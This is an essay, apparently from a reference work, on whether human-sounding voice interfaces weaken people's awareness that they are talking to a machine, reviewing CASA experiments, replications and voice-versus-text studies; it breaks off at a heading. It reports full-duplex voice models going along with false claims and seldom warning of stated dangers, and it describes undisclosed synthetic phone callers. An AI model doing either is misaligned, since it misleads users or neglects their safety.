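# Voice interfaces and users' awareness that they are talking to a machine

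## What it means to know you are talking to a machine

A voice interface is any system that a person uses by speaking and listening, such as a smart speaker, a chatbot's voice mode or an automated telephone caller. People respond to these systems somewhat as they respond to each other. They say please, hear a personality, guess at a gender and draw conclusions from it. Experimenters found this in the 1990s with fairly crude synthetic voices, in a research programme known as "computers as social actors". The voices have since become far better and more common. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that figure includes plain dictation. These changes have raised the worry that a human-sounding voice makes people less aware that they are talking to a machine.

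"Aware" can mean at least four things here, and two cases help to pull them apart.

In the first, a woman buys a smart speaker for her kitchen. She asks it for the weather and recipes, and after some weeks she also tells it how her day went. She thanks it. Nobody has hidden from her that it is a machine, since she bought it and plugged it in herself.

In the second, a man answers his phone. A friendly voice, with an "um" in it, wants to move his dental appointment and asks him to confirm his date of birth. The voice comes from software, and nothing in the call tells him so. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offers developers the technology for this, a conversational voice for phone calls, at five cents a minute. A phone call has no screen that could carry a label. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that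 the user then has only the voice to go on, and that it reaches people through a channel where they are used to finding a human.

### Four senses of awareness

*Recognition* means telling from the sound alone whether a voice is a machine's. The man on the phone lacks it. The woman may lack it too, since she might not be able to pick out her speaker's voice if someone played it among recordings of people. This doesn't matter in her kitchen, because she already knows that she bought a machine.

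*Standing belief* is the answer a person would give if asked whether the speaker is a machine. The woman would always answer correctly. The man would say he was talking to the receptionist.

*Attention in the moment* is whether the person is thinking about that belief during the conversation. At any given time, people are not thinking about most of what they know. Halfway through a story about her boss, the woman may not be thinking at all about the fact that she is talking to a machine, though she would answer correctly if a visitor asked.

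*Guidance of conduct* is whether a person's belief that she is talking to a machine shapes what she trusts, reveals or feels obliged to do. The belief guides her when she leaves out a medical detail because a company might store the recording, but not when she lets a smart speaker finish a long, unwanted answer because interrupting would feel rude.

Each of these can fail while the others hold or nearly hold. Recognition fails harmlessly in the kitchen, as it would on the phone if the caller first announced that it was an automated system. Attention can lapse while conduct stays sensible. Someone who decided long ago never to read out a card number to a smart speaker will keep to the habit without thinking about the reason. Guidance can also fail on its own. A person may hear that a voice is synthetic, know it and keep it in mind, yet still accept its answer about a drug dose as if a pharmacist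 had given it.

Standing belief is the awkward case because attention and guidance are both defined in terms of it, so neither can fully exist without it. But something close to them can. Suppose the man notices an odd rhythm in the machine's voice, attributes it to a bad line, and would still say "a person, I think" if asked. His stated belief is wrong, but he may still feel some suspicion and withhold his date of birth.

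The distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. Yelp uses OpenAI's model to answer calls to restaurants, and its chief technology officer reports, in a testimonial in OpenAI's announcement, that callers now speak in fuller and more natural sentences. Those callers may take the machine for a person, or they may know what it is and have found that it can handle ordinary speech, so they no longer speak to it in keywords. They would sound the same in either case. Someone would have to ask the callers what they believed, and even that would not settle what they had in mind while they were ordering, because the question itself would bring the matter to mind.

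### How a machine holds a spoken conversation

What a listener can tell from the sound depends on how the system produces it. The older design is a chain of separate components. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the version behind Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. A spoken "wake word" switches the system on, and a speech recogniser turns the request that follows into text. A second component converts the text into a structured query, a third writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Developers later replaced the two middle components with a large language model but kept the recogniser and synthesiser, as in the original ChatGPT Voice.

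In such a chain everything passes through text, which drops paralinguistic cues (what speech carries besides words), such as intonation, pauses, breaths, laughter and fillers like "um". *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sarcasm, where tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing the transcript. The recogniser's errors also carry into the reply. Each component waits for the one before it, so the delays add up, typically to several seconds according to Défossez and colleagues. In human conversation, the average gap between turns is about 230 milliseconds, measured across ten languages.

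The chain also needs the two sides to take turns, with one stopping before the other starts. In human conversation, however, overlapping speech takes up 10 to 20 per cent of spoken time, and listeners keep interjecting with backchannels such as "OK" and "I see", which show attention without taking over.

A speech-to-speech system takes in sound and answers in sound. An encoder converts the incoming waveform into a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a learned inventory of sounds, much as a text model's tokens are pieces of words. A language model predicts each sound token from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the predictions back into a waveform. The model processes a laugh or an intake of breath as a sequence of tokens, just as it does a word. Such a system can still use text. Moshi, a model released in 2024 by the French laboratory Kyutai, predicts a piece of text just ahead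 of the matching sound at each step, because its developers found that this greatly improved the linguistic quality of the speech.

A voice model can process sound directly and still depend on turns. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode processed audio within a single model but waited for silence before replying. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could treat a brief pause or background noise as the end of the user's turn and interrupt the user.

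The next step was the full-duplex system, which listens and talks at the same time. Arora and colleagues describe two ways to build one:

- With two channels, the model receives the user's sound and its own as parallel streams and produces output at every step, even if that output is silence.
- With a single channel, the model switches rapidly between taking in and giving out. It does so either in fixed slices of time or whenever it predicts a special token that stands for "speak" or "listen".

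Moshi has two channels and, in its developers' words, "always listens and always generates sound, either speech or silence". Most of its lifelike behaviour follows from this. It outputs speech or silence in steps of 80 milliseconds, about twelve times a second, and the design doesn't restrict speech to moments when the user has stopped talking. Its developers fine-tuned it on recorded telephone conversations, in which people murmur over each other, laugh before the other has finished and interrupt. A model that learns to predict such recordings will produce the same sounds at similar points, without a separate module for interrupting or a rule about when to say "mm-hm".

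Moshi answers in about 200 milliseconds, slightly faster than the human average. With the older chain, users had to wait at every turn, and each wait was another unintended hint that they were talking to a machine. The delay affected whether users kept this in mind as well as whether they recognized it, and full-duplex speech removes that delay.

Several companies now build on the same principle. OpenAI's GPT‑Live, which became ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026, sends questions that need search or long reasoning to a text model in the background and keeps talking while that model works. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex lets a developer pick its voice and write a description of the role it plays, such as a customer service agent.

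A well-timed "mm-hm" from a person is decent evidence that they are following. OpenAI invites the same inference about GPT‑Live, saying its "mhmm" is there "so you know it's following along". Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*. They played 40 spoken monologues to full-duplex models from five families, changing only one passage each time. A direct question made versions of Moshi and PersonaPlex more likely to start speaking, by 8 to 24 percentage points. A silence of a second and a half raised the rate at which the basic version of PersonaPlex started speaking from 10 to 83 per cent. A false claim, or a mention of something dangerous the speaker was about to do, changed the rate by at most six percentage points.

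The researchers then had the speaker fall silent for ten seconds so the models could respond. Moshi and PersonaPlex disputed the false claim in about one reply in seven, and warned of the danger in 4 to 7 per cent of replies. They often went along with the error. The experiment had no human listeners for comparison, and people are also reluctant to correct each other, so some of this failure to object might be lifelike, though replies that ignore a hazard are harder to explain that way. The experiment also didn't include GPT‑Live. Still, it shows that a system can have quite human timing while understanding little of what the other party is saying.

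### Dessa

A striking recent example is Dessa, a voice model that Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, presented in October 2026. Block writes on its *Dessa* web page that it trained the model from scratch on recordings of human conversation, with no text. Dessa is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it runs on a high-end laptop. In Block's published recordings, it laughs mid-sentence, murmurs agreement, and gasps quietly at a surprise before answering in what sounds like tearful gratitude. Block says it also built Dessa for safety, because a voice system that works through text cannot detect serious pain in a user's voice and continues as if nothing were wrong.

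Dessa was a research preview, and only a small group of safety researchers was to get early access. Block chose the six clips on the page, one of which has the model talking to GPT‑Live rather than to a person. The clips show what the model can do, but not how often it does it. In one of them, a person forgets the title of a film and Dessa completes the sentence. When Peng and colleagues tested PersonaPlex on speakers who had lost a word, it supplied the word in 36 per cent of its replies. Six selected clips cannot show how often Dessa would do so. Block also reports no test of whether listeners take Dessa for human. In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) treats the model as the end of the accidental safeguard that a robotic voice provided, which is a popular form of a broader argument.

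### The erosion argument

Set out in full, the argument that voice erodes awareness has five premises:

1. A voice triggers social responses. People behave towards a speaking machine in ways they normally keep for people.
2. These responses persist even when people know that the speaker is a machine.
3. The responses weaken awareness in at least one of its four senses.
4. Weakened awareness leads to deception, where a person comes to believe something false about who is speaking, or to overreliance, where a person accepts a machine's advice although it is wrong.
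5. Disclosure, meaning any way of telling a person that the speaker is a machine, can repair the damage.

Each premise calls for its own kind of evidence, and the sections below test them in turn.

Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that synthetic speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text does, even to users who know the system is artificial, because listeners automatically process intonation, accent and emotional inflection as signs of identity and intent. They warn that people who do not know they are dealing with an AI may give away sensitive information, trust its advice too much or fall for a fraud. They also warn of people gradually becoming suspicious of calls and messages in general because they can never be sure whether they are dealing with an AI. They recommend that a system say what it is whenever a user asks.

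On this account, the impression of personhood affects people whether or not they know they are talking to a machine, but the listed harms fall on people who do not know. Premise 3 has to connect the two groups, and it is not obvious that it can. People swear at their cars and talk at length to their dogs without being confused about what a car or a dog is. A woman who thanks her smart speaker might be just as clear about what it is. Her thanks are a social response, and counting them as a sign of weakened awareness would assume what is in dispute. A test of the premise needs a separate measure of what she believes, has in mind, or acts on.

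Premise 4 likewise covers two kinds of harm with different causes. Deception about who is speaking requires a false belief, so it threatens the man on the phone, but overreliance can grow in someone who has always known they are talking to a machine. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests for a similar range of harms. The people who probed the model for weaknesses looked at impersonation and scams, and also at emotional reliance, which users can develop even when they know the model is software.

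Finally, disclosure acts on standing belief. It would give the man on the phone a fact that he lacks and could use at once. The woman has known that fact since she opened the box. If her attention lapses, a well-timed reminder might help. If she has the fact in mind and it makes no difference to what she trusts or reveals, telling her again might change nothing, and the problem in premise 5 would need a remedy other than information.

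## Treating computers as people: the first experiments and their replication

The first two premises of the erosion argument are that people behave socially towards speaking machines, and that they still do so when they know they are talking to a machine. Much of the early evidence for both comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on 35 studies to argue that people treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places. They thought everyone does this, including programmers, even when they know better. Their work on computers is called the "computers as social actors" (CASA) programme.

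### The method

The CASA method repeats an experiment on people with a computer in place of one of the people. A researcher starts with a published finding, for instance that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is unearned. She rewrites the finding to be about praise from a computer, replaces the person giving praise in the original experiment with a computer tutor, and runs it with the original measures and statistics. Griffin describes an experiment Nass ran this way in a textbook chapter also called *The Media Equation*. Computers praised some people's problem-solving and criticised other people's, regardless of how they had done. People liked the flattering computers more and rated them as more helpful.

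This method avoids asking people whether they treat computers as people, which they deny. Its weakness is that the experiment has no human partner for comparison. If the results match the older ones, the researcher can say that a social rule applies to computers to some degree, but not that it applies as strongly as it does between people.

### The politeness experiment

People who ask how well they did get kinder answers than a third party who asks about them. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" Someone who tells the mayor he is doing fine may later give a pollster a less favorable answer. Answers to the mayor also vary less than answers to the pollster, because politeness pushes everyone towards the same reply.

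To see whether computers get the same courtesy, Reeves and Nass sat 22 people down, one at a time, at a black-and-white workstation that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each one, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. They believed the machine was choosing facts to suit them, though everyone saw the same ones in the same order. The computer then gave them a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying it had done a great job as a tutor.

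Half the participants rated the tutor on the machine they had just used. The other half answered the same questions on another computer across the room. The questions covered 22 adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "friendly". People who stayed at their machine gave it higher ratings on 20 of the 22, and their ratings varied less. When the researchers told them about the prediction afterwards, all of them said they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer.

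A second version replaced the other computer with a paper questionnaire and gave the same result. In a third, a recorded human voice taught participants through a small speaker attached to the computer and then praised the teaching. One group heard a request for a rating from the same voice on the same machine, a second group heard it from a different voice on a different machine, and a third group filled in a form. The first group again gave the most favorable ratings. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports a text study and a voice study of this kind, each with 30 participants divided among three conditions, or about ten per group.

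Reeves and Nass concluded that voice had made the interaction no more social than text had, which counts against the view that voice in particular makes people treat computers socially. The next section covers whether later comparisons of speech with text agree.

The voice version also changed both the voice and the machine, so it can't show which of them people were being polite to. An earlier experiment by Nass and Jonathan Steuer had varied the two separately. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, report that changing the voice affected how accurate and fair people found a computer's evaluation more than changing the machine did, so people seem to have treated the voice as the evaluator.

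The politeness results may have a more mundane explanation. People still sitting at the screen that had just displayed "great job" may have had the praise fresher in mind than people who had walked across the room. That would raise their ratings and, since everyone had read the same praise, make them more alike, even if nobody was being polite. The three versions don't clearly rule this out.

### Gender and personality in a voice

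Nass, Moon and Green (1997) wanted to know how little it takes to trigger a gender stereotype. Their forty participants worked with talking computers whose only gender cue was the voice. The researchers didn't mislead participants about where the voices came from.

In one experiment, a computer tutor taught participants facts about computers and technology, and about love and relationships. A second computer quizzed them, and a third, using a different voice from the tutor's, praised the tutor's teaching. According to *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reviews these experiments, participants thought the tutor more competent when a male voice had praised it, and they found a female-voiced evaluator less friendly than a male-voiced one. They also rated a female-voiced tutor as more informative about love, and a male-voiced tutor as more informative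 about computers.

The voices were recordings of real men and women, so a participant who heard a woman was in a sense right. In 2000, Lee, Nass and Brave removed that explanation by using synthetic speech. They gave 48 people a series of social dilemmas and had a synthetic voice recommend a solution to each, using two voices that differed only in pitch. The lower, male-sounding voice had more influence on people's choices, and they found it more trustworthy. Women went along more with the higher voice, though, and men with the lower one.

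Nass and Lee then varied the speaking rate, volume, pitch and pitch range of synthetic voices to make one sound extroverted and another introverted, and had them read out book reviews on a bookselling website. Listeners recognised the personalities and preferred the voice that matched their own. They also preferred the reviews it read. This follows the rule that people like those who resemble them. Wording alone can produce the same effect. Griffin describes two text-only computers that gave the same advice on surviving in a desert, but one said users should "definitely" rate the flashlight higher and the other said "perhaps" they should. Dominant students preferred the first computer and submissive students the second.

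A 2004 experiment by Lee and Nass bears most directly on the second premise. They presented five favourable reviews of a book, either all in one synthetic voice or each in a different one. Five voices persuaded people more than one did, as five people who agree would. Lee and Nass then repeated the experiment, this time telling participants that the voices were artificial and explaining how a computer produces them. According to Schneider, the effect persisted, though five voices might also be more persuasive because they are less monotonous than one, without any social response.

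All of these studies were small, and a much larger one found no such effects. *Does Voice Matter?* (Couper, Singer and Tourangeau, 2004) reported on 1,396 completed telephone interviews about drinking, drugs, sex and other sensitive subjects. Human interviewers conducted 400 of them. In the other 996, an interviewer asked a few opening questions, explained the automated system and transferred the respondent to it. The system used a recorded human voice, a fairly human-sounding synthetic voice or a mechanical-sounding one, each in male and female versions.

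Respondents gave much the same answers to the sensitive questions whichever of the three types of voice they heard. In each condition, between 31 and 32 per cent said they had smoked marijuana. If people treat a voice as a social presence, they should be more embarrassed in front of a more human one. Respondents did hear the difference, rating how human the three types sounded at an average of 3.9, 3.0 and 2.4 on a scale from one to five. The gender of the voice made no difference either, even to answers about the proper roles of men and women.

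This result suggests that a stereotype that is easy to produce in a tutoring session may have little effect on how people behave with a voice in other settings. It doesn't refute the laboratory studies, because participants in those studies mostly judged the computer, while survey respondents answered questions about themselves and had little to interact with.

### Mindlessness

In a 2000 review, Nass and Moon explained these results as mindlessness. A person notices a few familiar cues, such as a voice or a question that calls for an answer, and follows a well-practised routine, such as politeness, without attending to the facts that make the routine inappropriate. Mindlessness can also explain cases where a mistaken belief about the machine is very unlikely. In one of the studies Nass and Moon review, people thought a television set described as a specialist provided better content than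 one described as a generalist, though presumably none of them believed the television had any expertise.

Reeves and Nass give several reasons for rejecting the obvious alternative explanation, that participants believed the computer had feelings to hurt. They had chosen people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs. None of them guessed that the study was about politeness, so they weren't performing for the experimenter, and all denied having been polite.

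Politeness to the programmer does not seem to explain the ratings. Participants said they had never thought about the programmer, and Reeves and Nass add a better argument. The people who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they had as much reason to spare that person's feelings on the second machine as on the first, yet the ratings were lower on the second.

This case against belief is fairly convincing, but it uses self-reports inconsistently. Reeves and Nass reject participants' reports that they weren't polite, arguing that people can't observe their own automatic responses, yet accept the same participants' reports that they weren't pretending. A later section discusses whether people might knowingly play along with a machine, a question that needs better evidence than these reports.

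Mindlessness also differs from the explanation that Reeves and Nass offered in 1996, which was evolutionary. They argued that for some 200,000 years anything that behaved socially was a person, so the human brain treats whatever behaves socially as one and has had no time to adapt to computers. Nass and Moon's review describes politeness as an overlearned behaviour, which suggests a habit. Both explanations fit the 1990s findings, but only habit would allow people's behaviour to have changed since, because thirty years is enough time to learn new habits but too little for the brain to evolve.

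### The 2023 replication

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the text version of the politeness experiment with 132 participants, mostly of student age, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used the original scripts. Participants read twenty facts and took a twelve-question quiz, and the computer told each participant that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. Afterwards, 74 people rated the tutor on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

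| | People in the two groups | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer | Spread of ratings, same computer | Spread of ratings, different computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Heyselaar | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Heyselaar did not find the effect in either the averages or the spread. The original gap was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is enormous for social psychology, and a gap that large in a study of twenty people is often an overestimate. A rough calculation from Heyselaar's group sizes suggests that her data can't rule out a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The data are incompatible with a gap close to the original size.

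It is less clear that her participants had stopped being polite. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume that all devices are connected. If participants thought the tutor could read what they typed next door, they may have been polite on both machines. Her averages fit this explanation fairly well, since both are close to that of the supposedly polite group in the original study and well above that of the supposedly frank one. The spreads also suggest it. This is weak evidence, because the two groups of students lived thirty years and an ocean apart and may just have had different opinions of the tutor. Still, the design can't distinguish between everyone being polite and nobody being polite, and Heyselaar didn't ask participants whether they thought the computers were connected.

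She herself concludes that the effect is specific to new technology. In the early 1990s even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and email on them, so a computer that taught them, marked their work and commented on its own performance surprised them. She sorts later studies by whether the technology was new at the time. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and to Alexa, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

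This list seems to decide what counts as new by looking at the result. It's hard to see why a chatbot was no longer new in 2003, or why robots stopped being new between 2016 and 2021, when most people still hadn't encountered one. Heyselaar also didn't measure how familiar her participants were with anything resembling the tutor. Her replication is good evidence against the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer, and so against the strong form of the evolutionary account, but it is much weaker evidence for novelty as the explanation.

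Heyselaar's replication provides even less evidence about voice. To stay close to the original experiment, it used no sound, and the computer called itself "this computer", never "I". This text-only tutor from 2022 was about as different as a computer tutor can be from a voice model that laughs and interrupts.

### Repeating the experiments with modern voices

Schneider's thesis includes a politeness experiment on an Amazon Echo smart speaker. The device asked 100 students 25 questions about university life and then responded in one of three ways. It thanked them, apologised that it may have misunderstood some answers, or told them that they had spoken unclearly or made no sense. It then asked twelve questions aloud, such as "How polite was I?", which the students answered with a rating from one to seven. The students then moved to a desktop computer and rated the device again in writing.

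Students rated the device's friendliness 0.3 to 0.6 of a point higher when they gave their ratings aloud to the device than when they gave them in writing. Ratings of competence showed no reliable difference. The spoken ratings always came first, so the order or the medium may explain part of the gap. Saying "two" aloud in an empty room may feel harsher than clicking on it, regardless of who is asking. A better design would have the device and a second device with a different voice each ask for the ratings, in varying order.

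The same experiment provides a modest test of the novelty explanation. Half of the students had never used a voice assistant. If social responses come from novelty, these students should have reacted more strongly to the device's manners than the others. Both groups rated the rude version lower, and Schneider found no sign that experience affected the size of the difference. But only eleven of the students had used voice assistants for more than three years, so the result is weak evidence about people who grow up with them.

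In 2024 Jones and Zellou published a modern version of the voice-gender experiment, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*. They had 85 American students learn facts from an app called TutorBot, which used Amazon's synthetic voices. Each student heard a male voice teach one of the two original subjects, love and computers, and a female voice teach the other. The voice's gender did not significantly affect how competent, knowledgeable, likeable or helpful the students found the tutor. Students rated female voices somewhat more helpful on love than on computers, which matches the direction of the original result, but the difference was not significant.

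The students did respond to accent. Half of them heard voices with a Castilian Spanish accent, and they rated their tutors as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than the other half rated the American-sounding ones. They remembered about as many of the facts, and the words were on the screen, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the lower ratings. The Spanish voices may have been worse at reading English, and a listener could mark them down for that without prejudice. If the ratings do reflect prejudice, the students would have dropped one stereotype and kept another, which counts against the idea that people have stopped responding socially to familiar machines.

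Other recent results on gender are mixed. In another of Schneider's experiments, 121 participants applied gender stereotypes to a smart speaker according to its voice, and the voice also affected how far they conformed to the speaker. An experiment with talking smartphones found that women rated a male-voiced phone as more competent, but men did not. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, offer one possible reason for the inconsistency. Recent research suggests that people sometimes regard a female-voiced assistant as neutral or as something else, so replacing a male voice with a female one may no longer change the gender listeners perceive from man to woman.

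### Revising the theory

Lombard and Xu replace the claim that all media trigger social responses with a ranking of cues. A face, eye gaze, gestures, a humanlike shape and a human-sounding voice are "primary" cues, each of which should be enough to produce a social response. A machine-sounding voice and the use of language are "secondary" cues, neither of which is enough by itself. They also allow that a social response can be either mindless or mindful. In a mindful response, people consciously see the machine as humanlike. Personality, experience and setting also affect the response.

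This makes it less surprising that Dutch students in 2022 did not respond socially to a screen of text. But Lombard and Xu also hold that responsiveness alone should be enough to prompt social responses, and Heyselaar's tutor marked people's answers and appeared to choose which facts to show them. The telephone survey is also a problem for the theory, because a recorded human voice, which is as human-sounding as a voice can be, changed neither people's answers nor how much the survey felt like a conversation. The theory has so many cues and conditions that it can be made to fit most results after the fact, and it needs more predictions that could fail.

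In 2020, Gambino, Fox and Ratan proposed a different revision. They argued that people have now dealt with talking machines for years and have learned scripts for them, so they no longer have to borrow the scripts they use with people. One such script is speaking to an automated phone line in keywords. Another may be filling in a feedback form. In 1994, a computer asking users to rate it was unusual enough that they responded politely. Most people have since filled in many feedback forms and know that a mediocre rating won't hurt anyone's feelings.

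Scripts explain Heyselaar's result about as well as novelty does. If novelty is the cause, social responses to voice assistants should fade as the devices become ordinary. If people learn scripts, they should settle into whatever habits get results, some of which could be social. A person might give one assistant curt orders and thank another for years, while knowing that both are machines. Separating the two explanations would take long studies of the same users.

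### What a social response shows about awareness

The original experiments don't show whether users recognize that they are talking to a machine, because the participants could see the computer. Respondents in the telephone survey noticed that some voices sounded more human than others but answered them alike, so how human a voice sounds does not always affect how people treat it.

A social response is also poor evidence of what a person believes they are talking to. The computer users at Stanford knew they were using a computer, and Lee and Nass's listeners had heard how a computer makes a voice, yet both groups responded socially. That doesn't show that everyone who responds socially knows what they are talking to. The participants in these studies could hardly have been mistaken, but a man who takes a call from a synthetic receptionist easily could be, and his politeness would look the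 same as theirs.

According to the mindlessness account, people who know they are using a machine don't have this in mind when they respond. None of these experiments measured attention at that moment. The researchers inferred the supposed lapse in attention from people's behaviour, so it is risky to use that behaviour as evidence of the lapse. Lee and Nass's results are also a problem for the account, because the explanation of synthetic speech should have reminded participants that the voice was artificial. Either they forgot this within minutes, or people can have it in mind and still respond to the voice socially.

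The clearest results concern how people's beliefs about what they are talking to guide their behaviour, and these results partly contradict CASA. Schechtman et al. had people hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those who believed this did far more of the things people do to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that interviewees tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer labelled human than on one labelled a computer. Both experiments compared people who thought they were dealing with a human with people who thought they were dealing with a computer, which the CASA method doesn't do. The belief made a large difference, even if it doesn't remove every social response.

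Belief probably made a difference in the telephone survey as well. About 26 per cent of people interviewed by a human said they had smoked marijuana, compared with 31 to 32 per cent of those interviewed by the machine. For buying or renting pornographic videos, the figures were 4 per cent and 8 to 10 per cent. Some of the gap may come from answering on a keypad, which nobody in the room can overhear. Nearly a quarter of those transferred to the machine also dropped out, and they may have been the more guarded ones. Still, the most likely explanation is that people were franker because they knew no one was listening, even though their answers went to the same researchers either way.

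## What a voice or a body adds to the same words

Apart from the politeness studies, in which speech and text produced similar results, few early experiments could show how much the sound of a voice matters. A direct test has one group read an answer and another group hear the same words. Researchers can test the effect of a body in a similar way, by having the same voice give the same answer from a loudspeaker and from a robot.

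### Why the sound might matter

Hearing a stranger say a sentence lets people guess her age, sex and home region, whether she is tired or annoyed, and whether she means what she is saying. The same sentence in writing gives few clues to who wrote it. People can also form impressions of personality from very little sound. In 2014 Phil McAleer and colleagues had 320 people rate the personalities of 64 strangers from recordings of the word "hello", each lasting less than a second. The raters agreed closely about who sounded trustworthy and who sounded dominant. Because every speaker said the same word, the agreement can only have come from the sound. The raters were trying to form impressions, and those impressions may have been wrong, but a single "hello" gave them almost nothing to reason from.

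Changes in a speaker's pace and pitch also reflect their thinking. Speakers slow down before a difficult word, hurry through a familiar part and stress what they care about. Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley, psychologists who study how people perceive other minds, have argued that such paralinguistic cues are especially good at conveying that there is a mind behind the words. If so, a synthetic voice that reproduces these cues should also give the impression of a mind, whether or not a mind produced them.

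Someone who doesn't know that a voice comes from a machine could form a lasting false belief that they are talking to a person. For someone who does know, the voice could at most make the machine seem more like a person, and perhaps make it easier to forget for a while that it isn't one.

### Reading a script and hearing it

In four experiments published in 2016, Schroeder and Epley gave participants a script without telling them whether a human or a computer had created it, and asked them which it was. Some participants read the script and others heard someone speak it. Those who heard it were more likely to say that a human had created it, whether the real author was a person or a computer.

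In the same experiments, some participants watched a video of a person performing the script, with subtitles in place of the sound. They were no more likely to infer a human author than people who only read the text, so seeing a face and body did not have the effect that hearing a voice did. The voice's advantage over text disappeared when the researchers removed its natural variation in pace and intonation.

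These experiments measured standing belief, but about an unusual question. Participants judged who had written the words, and because a human can read out a computer's words, a careful listener could be sure that the voice was human and still have no idea who wrote the script. Participants seem to have treated evidence about the speaker as evidence about the author. That inference is normally safe on the telephone, since callers mostly make up their own sentences, and the man with the dental appointment would make it without noticing. But nobody had told the participants who the author was, so the results don't show how a voice affects someone who already knows.

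Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested people who knew they were talking to a machine. The 2,165 participants, American adults aged 18 to 90, each completed twenty trials. In each trial, they clicked a button to put a set question about medicines, health, careers, travel or cooking to what looked like a chatbot, and a prepared answer appeared in a speech bubble. For half the participants, a synthetic female voice also read the answer aloud. The answers were identical except for their opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

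At the end, participants rated the system on five scales: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent. The voice raised the total, which could range from 5 to 25, by about 0.7 of a point, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. This assumes the usual form of the study's coding, in which the regression coefficient of 0.36 is half the gap between the groups. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person who heard the voice would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55 per cent of the time. Whether the system called itself "I" made no difference to the total.

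That effect is small, and some of it may not be anthropomorphism. A pleasant synthetic voice gives people much more to rate as natural or lifelike than a line of text does, and competence isn't a specifically human trait either. The ratings measure how human the system seemed, which isn't one of the four senses of awareness. Nobody asked the participants whether they were dealing with a machine, and the questions referred to it as "the system" throughout.

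The voice also made the answers seem more accurate, raising the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about a fifth. The effect was roughly half as large for answers about medicines. The paper reports a standard error for this estimate that is a seventh to a tenth the size of those in its similar analyses of other ratings. This is almost certainly wrong, since the participants were the same. With a standard error of the usual size, the effect would be a little under three standard errors from zero instead of 23. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figures suggest.

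The voice had no overall effect on how risky people thought it would be to rely on the answers, whether they said they would check them against other sources, or how trustworthy they found the system. The question about checking comes closest to measuring behavior, although people only reported what they would do and were not observed doing it.

Cohn and colleagues added speech to the text rather than replacing it, so people who heard the voice got each answer twice and may have understood it better or spent longer on it. A follow-up analysis, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, found that the voice affected every generation, but it used the same data, so it isn't a replication.

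### When text seems more human than speech

*Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used either a text-based virtual assistant or a voice-based one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people rated the text assistant as more human-like, whether or not the voice assistant also displayed a record of the conversation. Voice was also more mentally demanding, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. This is close to the opposite of what the erosion argument predicts, though people can notice an attempt to persuade them without keeping in mind that a machine is making it.

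Text can seem more human than a flat synthetic voice. People spend much of the day exchanging typed messages with friends and colleagues, so they associate chat replies with people, whereas they associate a flat synthetic voice with machines. Text also leaves readers to imagine how a sentence would sound, while listeners hear the poor delivery.

A later experiment by a partly overlapping team fits this explanation. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a synthetic voice whose intonation took account of what the user already knew, as people do when they stress what is new to a listener. The agent with fitting intonation gave people a better opinion of the brand than the text agent did. Based on a statistical analysis,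 the researchers attributed this difference to the agent seeming more human and more personal. They suggest that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before people find it more human-like.

These results complicate a claim by Gausen and colleagues, who describe the shift from text to voice as a "discontinuous jump in risk". They cite the camera experiment as evidence that voice strengthens psychological effects, and it does support that for a voice with the right intonation. But if there is a quality threshold, the jump comes between bad voices and good ones, and a bad voice can have weaker effects than text. Voice models that laugh and hesitate are presumably well past any such threshold, so Gausen and colleagues may be right about current products, though the older experiments with cruder voices can't establish that.

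Some of the effects that people attribute to voice may also come from the conversational format. In two preregistered experiments with 1,222 participants, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* compared identical information from three apparent sources: a chatbot that answered in text, a voice assistant and an online encyclopedia. The information on half of the topics contained factual errors or contradictions. Participants judged the information more credible when it came from the chatbot or the voice assistant than when it came from the encyclopedia. Without the chatbot for comparison, this would have looked like an effect of voice.

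### The same voice from a speaker and from a robot

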